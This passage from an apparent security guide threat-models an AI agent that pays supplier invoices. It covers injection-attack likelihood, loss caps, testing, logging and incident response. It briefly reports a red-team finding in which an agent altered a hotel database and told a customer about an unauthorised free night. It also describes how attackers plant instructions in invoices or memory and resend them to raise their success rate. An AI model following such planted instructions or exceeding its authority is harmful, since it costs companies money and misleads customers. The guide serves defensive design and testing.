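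### Likelihood

Suppose the agent reads 2,000 documents a month and 0.1% of them, or two a month, contain an attack. Attacks on the most resistant model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, the repeated-attempt formula gives about a 1% chance that at least one attack works in a month. At 5%, close to the Arena's average for agents that used tools, the chance is about 10%. Over a year, the two chances rise to 11% and 71%.

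These figures are too low for a targeted attacker, who decides how many malicious documents to send. Sending 40 different invoices in a month would raise the chance of at least one success to 18% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher one. The attacker could also practise on a private copy of a similar agent, so that the first invoice the company receives works. Kurakin and colleagues found that every model they tested became less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable, so the success rate could also rise.

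An attacker can improve the odds of success just by resending the same text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated that a very small open model would follow at least one of ten varied injections 99.6% of the time, and 93.6% of the time if the attacker kept resending one prompt. A stronger model would resist much better, but the company still shouldn't assume that an invoice is harmless because its injection failed once.

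A filter would make an unskilled attacker less likely to succeed, but a targeted attacker would adapt to it. In Milliman's exercise, a filter on user requests blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, though DeepKeep, the security company that attacked the agent, also supplied the filter. If the filter did equally well on invoices, and the attacks it missed were no more likely than others to fool the model, the 10% monthly chance of a successful attack would fall to about 0.6%. The filter would also block about 80 legitimate documents a month while catching two malicious ones.

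The calculation covers only attacks that arrive in documents. The number of invoices doesn't affect whether a software supplier publishes a bad update, so the company needs to judge the risk from the changed payment tool separately.

### Impact

In the first design, an attacker who controls the agent can have it make ten payments of €5,000 an hour. If the company takes four hours to notice, it can lose 5,000 × 10 × 4 = €200,000. If the attack starts on Friday evening and goes unnoticed for 60 hours, the company can lose €3 million.

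The maximum loss is a better guide than the average for setting the limits. A 1% monthly chance of losing €200,000 gives an average loss of €2,000 a month, but the company would probably lose nothing for years and then perhaps €200,000 in a morning.

The revised design removes the account number from the agent's payment request. The agent specifies the supplier, order and amount. The payment service, which the finance team runs, then looks up the account. Before anyone adds or changes an account in the register, an employee calls the supplier on a number from the contract, never one from the invoice or email. If ten suppliers change banks in a month, staff make ten calls, few enough to take each one seriously.

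The payment service also limits payments without individual approval to a total of €20,000 in any 24 hours. A cap that resets at midnight would let an attack that spans midnight use two days' allowance.

| Design | Most the company could lose in 4 hours | Most it could lose in 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First design | €200,000 | €3,000,000 |
| Daily cap only | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Daily cap and approval of new or changed accounts | Nothing to an unapproved account, up to €20,000 to existing suppliers | Nothing to an unapproved account, up to €60,000 to existing suppliers |

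If the employee approves a false account by mistake, the cap still limits the loss to the amounts in the second row. But if the company normally pays €16,000 a day this way, a busy day at the end of the month will exceed the cap, and some suppliers will have to wait until a person releases their payments.

Some harm remains even if every control works. A dishonest supplier can bill for poor-quality goods that match an order. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's systems may be able to collect money from its real account. A manipulated agent can pay the wrong existing supplier, though the company has a better chance of getting that money back. The agent could also leave invoices unpaid or reveal prices to a supplier's agent. The company could limit disclosure by restricting outgoing messages to a few fixed questions about that supplier's orders.

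Enforcing these limits outside the model is worth the inconvenience. According to the calculations in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a warning in the prompt barely changed the small model's chance of failing within ten attempts. One design with checks outside the model had a failure rate of 7.7%, and those remaining failures are another reason to keep the cap.

### Tests

Each path in the table needs at least two tests. The first gives the agent a malicious document and records whether the model follows its instructions. The second assumes the model has failed and sends the harmful request straight to the payment service with the agent's token. If the model happens to resist the document in the first test, only the second shows whether the payment service would block the request.

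To test the hidden instruction, the company could adapt the scenario format that Dziemian and colleagues used in the Arena. It could use a routine payment run, put the injection in a PDF invoice, and count an attack as successful if the payment service accepts an unregistered account. It should also run the same task with a clean invoice, because a system that refuses every payment would pass the security test.

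Tests can also use harmless goals. Kurakin and colleagues had attackers aim for random harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, because a model might refuse a harmful action without having learned to ignore outsiders' instructions. The invoice agent's testers could plant a request to look up an irrelevant order. If the agent looks it up, it has followed an outsider's instructions, even though no money was lost.

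Milliman's exercise is a useful model for an outside test. DeepKeep ran many attacks automatically, and its researchers handled the harder multi-turn conversations. They had only the agent's public address, not its code, and reported nine findings. For example, the agent added a column to the hotel database and told a customer that it had added a free night when nobody had authorised one. The invoice agent's testers should check the register and a test bank account as well as the agent's replies.

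The company only needs to run a boundary test a few times, because ordinary software that refuses an unregistered account should do so every time. Testing the model takes far more attempts. To be 95% confident that the model's failure rate for a given set of attacks is below 0.5%, the company would need about 600 randomly chosen attempts with no successful attack.

Public tests are moving towards complete products. According to Reflection AI, the Arena has run repeatedly since late 2025, and its scenarios include unintended financial transactions. Reflection AI is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty in which people attack agents in their production harnesses. The company can use these tests to help choose a model or harness, but not to check its supplier register.

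### Logs

OpenAI lists the minimum a company should record for each action. The record for a payment that the service has held might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the task, and which agent ran it | Daily payment run, invoice agent, task 4817 |
| What the agent had read | References to the invoice, the order and two memories, with the source of each |
| What it requested | Pay supplier 208 €3,200 for invoice 5512 |
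| The decision and the rule behind it | Held because the supplier's account changed yesterday |
| Who approved it, and what they saw | Nobody yet |
| What actually happened | No payment in the bank's records |

The shared task number lets an investigator connect these entries with the company's other security records. References to documents are usually better than full copies because invoices can contain personal data, but the company must then keep the originals unchanged. The agent must not have write access to the log. The agencies' guidance also recommends holding any request to delete records until a person approves it.

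### The response drill

OpenAI divides incident response into stopping, containing, recovering and learning. The company running the invoice agent can practise these stages with a drill in which a supplier phones to say a payment hasn't arrived, and the finance team finds that the money went to an unknown account.

The team first stops the agent and then revokes its tokens, which may still work after the agent stops. Neither step recalls a payment that the service has already accepted, so the team also freezes the payment queue and asks the bank to recall recent transfers. Someone tries each old token to confirm that it no longer works. Software can pause payments automatically after several refused accounts, but people should make the less clear-cut decisions.

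Before cleaning anything up, the team saves the evidence. *SoK* (2026) recommends preserving the logs, the conversation, the retrieved documents and a copy of the memory. If someone deletes the false memory first, the company may never learn which email it came from.

Switching to another model doesn't end the incident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the cause may be in a skill, a tool, a startup instruction or the memory. It recommends rebuilding each from a protected, known-good source, and rebuilding memories from records that show where they came from. Restoring last week's memory database could bring back the false bank detail. The agent must also have no access to the backups.

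The company should decide in advance what conditions must be met before the invoice agent returns to service. The team must have found how the attack got in and closed that path, or removed the tool it might have used. Old tokens must all be rejected, finance staff must have checked the register against signed contracts, and the original attack must fail in a test. The agent then returns in stages, at first only preparing payments that a person releases. Staff also need a way to pay suppliers without the agent, or unpaid bills will put pressure on the team to restart it too early.

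The drill also tests the four-hour estimate. If the team takes six hours to notice the false payment, the first design's possible loss rises from €200,000 to €300,000, while the loss under the daily cap stays the same. *SoK* recommends turning the incident into tests that the company repeats after later changes. OpenAI suggests drills for a compromised capability and for an attempted transfer of sensitive data, so the next drill could involve a supplier's agent that asks for competitors' prices.

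### Owner and reviews

The head of accounts payable owns the invoice agent because they can decide whether the added safety is worth a delayed payment. The security team runs the tests and can stop the agent without asking first. Each boundary has a named owner, such as the finance manager who controls the supplier register.

A new model, a changed tool, another supplier's agent, a higher payment limit or a new use of the invoice agent's output triggers a review. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents gradually came to trust the procurement agent's work, so one compromise could affect them all. If the company's budgeting agent starts relying on the invoice agent's records, the threat model has to include it even though the invoice agent hasn't changed.

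### One-page checklist

- **Task:** Write down what the agent may do, what it may not do, and who owns it.
- **Inputs:** List everything it reads, who can change each item, and which decisions that item may affect.
- **Access:** List its tools and credentials, and remove any access the task doesn't need.
- **Effects:** Include disclosures, false reports and missed actions as well as changes to records or money.
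- **Paths:** Trace each low-trust input to each serious effect, and name a boundary outside the model.
- **Likelihood:** Calculate one estimate for routine attacks and another for someone targeting the company.
- **Impact:** Multiply the largest action by its rate and the time to detection, then repeat for a long weekend.
- **Approval:** Let the system's designers or operators decide when the agent needs approval, and keep requests few enough for people to read.
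- **Tests:** Attack the model and each boundary separately, and check the affected system.
- **Logs:** Record the request, the decision and the actual result where the agent can't change them.
- **Response:** Practise stopping the agent, revoking its tokens and freezing unfinished work.
- **Recovery:** Agree the conditions for a restart, and keep a way to do the work without the agent.
- **Review:** Repeat the relevant checks after a change to the model, tools, access, limits or use of the output.
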